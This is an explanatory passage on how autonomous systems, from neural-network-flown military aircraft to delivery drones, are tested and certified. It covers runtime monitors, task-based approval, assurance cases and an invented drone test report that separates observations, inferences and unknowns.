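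Handing over control carries risks of its own. The Department of Defense reports that in 2023 experts analysed an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, looking for control actions that could lead to an accident. Although the aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, they found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the transition safe may itself have been unsafe.

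Where no safety software exists yet, Porter and colleagues suggest a human operator as the backup, but only for tasks that a person can meaningfully supervise. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence for certification when a validated monitor is on board. That is reasonable only for the hazards the monitor covers. For example, a monitor that keeps a drone inside a boundary does not prevent it from landing on the wrong roof within that boundary.

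### Approval in stages

Authorities can also approve a system for some tasks but not others, much as people earn qualifications one at a time. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification. It makes each claim narrower and therefore easier to support, although judging performance on a complex task may remain partly subjective.

Porter and colleagues combine the idea with a way of collecting evidence for the next task, modelled on medical training. A new doctor performs the less dangerous procedures under supervision, and the supervisor asks what the doctor would do in the more dangerous ones. Similarly, an autonomous combat aircraft could enter service with its electronic attack software already in place but with approval only for reconnaissance. On each mission it would record what it would have done if it had also been allowed to attack targets electronically. If evaluators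 find these decisions sound, the aircraft may carry out such attacks after a human has approved each one, and later with less supervision.

Recorded decisions of this kind come from real use, so the tester does not have to guess the mix of conditions. They are better evidence about single choices than about sequences. If the software would have turned left while the aircraft flew straight, the record does not show what the enemy would have done next or how the software would have responded. An expert also has to judge whether each choice was right.

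The Department of Defense expects that future autonomous systems will also need testing after they enter service, because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to provoke failures in the fielded system.

It also suggests plotting failures over time and extending the curve to predict when the system will be good enough, but cautions that most models for such curves don't account for changes in the environment. Extending the curve into next year requires an assumption about untested conditions, as does interpolating between test results at two wind speeds.

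### Putting the evidence into one argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim such as "this drone is safe enough for daytime deliveries". Its writers break the main claim down into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. They also list defeaters, which are reasons why a step might be wrong, and answer them. For the delivery drone, part of the case might look like this:

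| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies only in permitted conditions | weather limits, surveyed pads | fog forms after take-off |
| It rarely fails in those conditions | random landings | new customers live in different surroundings |
| The monitor keeps it inside the fence | forced attempts to leave | one bad signal misleads both programs |
| Failures in service come to light | automatic recording | nobody reviews the near misses |

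Sparrow and colleagues recommend arguments of this kind and cite a precedent. The American military fields explosive devices after analyses have put the probability of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, which no practical number of tests could confirm. But engineers can analyse a fuse using the physics of its parts, which does not help them analyse decisions a system has learned to make. The precedent therefore gives more support for using this kind of argument than for expecting it to be as strong when applied to autonomous systems.

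When interpolation is unsupported, the weakest step in the testers' argument is the inference from "it worked at the settings we tested" to "it works at the settings in between". If there is a 1% chance that the measurements mislead and a 30% chance that the interpolation does, the chance that at least one misleads is up to 31%. Doubling the number of runs might halve the 1%, which would lower the total only to 30.5%. Testers do better to replace the inference, either with random runs from real use or with a restriction or monitor that makes the claim unnecessary.

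The percentages in such a calculation are usually judgements. The Department of Defense concedes that overall confidence in an assurance case is hard to assess. A well-organised case can therefore look more certain than it is, especially if the people who write it also choose which defeaters to list.

### A model test report

The following report is about an invented delivery drone. The operator wants to use it by day, in winds of up to 8 m/s, with one drone at each pad. A landing more than 2 m from the pad's centre counts as a failure. The testers froze the software before the first run, and no earlier version had failed the trial.

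| What the testers observed |
|---|
| In 96 planned landings, 12 at each combination of two winds (2 and 8 m/s), two light levels and two payloads, the drone never failed. The average error was 0.6 m in the weaker wind and 1.2 m in the stronger. |
| In 600 landings at addresses and times drawn at random from last year's daytime orders, it never failed. |
| In 300 forced attempts to leave the fenced area, the monitor stopped it every time. |
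| On 1,200 night deliveries that a remote pilot landed, the software recorded its own choice of landing point. It chose wrongly four times. |

| What they inferred | Under which assumption |
|---|---|
| With 95% confidence, fewer than 0.5% of daytime landings fail. | The landings were independent, and next year's orders resemble last year's. |
| If some conditions become up to 20 times as common, fewer than 10% fail. | The landings were independent, and every new condition also occurred last year. |
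| At 5 m/s the average error is about 0.9 m. | The error grows in a straight line between 2 and 8 m/s. |
| With 95% confidence, the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts to leave. | Real attempts resemble the forced ones. |

| What remains unknown |
|---|
| In which conditions the remaining failures occur, if there are any |
| How the drone behaves in snow, which did not fall last year |
| What happens when a second drone hovers near the pad |
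| How a night landing would continue after the software had made its own choice |
| Whether any of these results hold for the next software version |

The planned landings add little to the estimate of the failure rate, because twelve successes at one combination show only that its failure rate is below 22%. The operator can use them to see how wind affects accuracy, which the random landings would show less clearly because strong wind is uncommon. The straight-line estimate for 5 m/s is the only result that depends on interpolation, and the testers can check it against random landings in similar winds.

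On this evidence, the operator could approve daytime landings and keep the remote pilot at night. It would also have to keep other drones away from the pad, because the report contains no results for two drones. At 200 deliveries a day, the drones would complete another 2,995 landings in 15 days, and if none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would drop from 0.5% to 0.1%. But if the true rate were just under 0.5%, about 15 of those landings would fail, so the operator should begin with pads well away from people.
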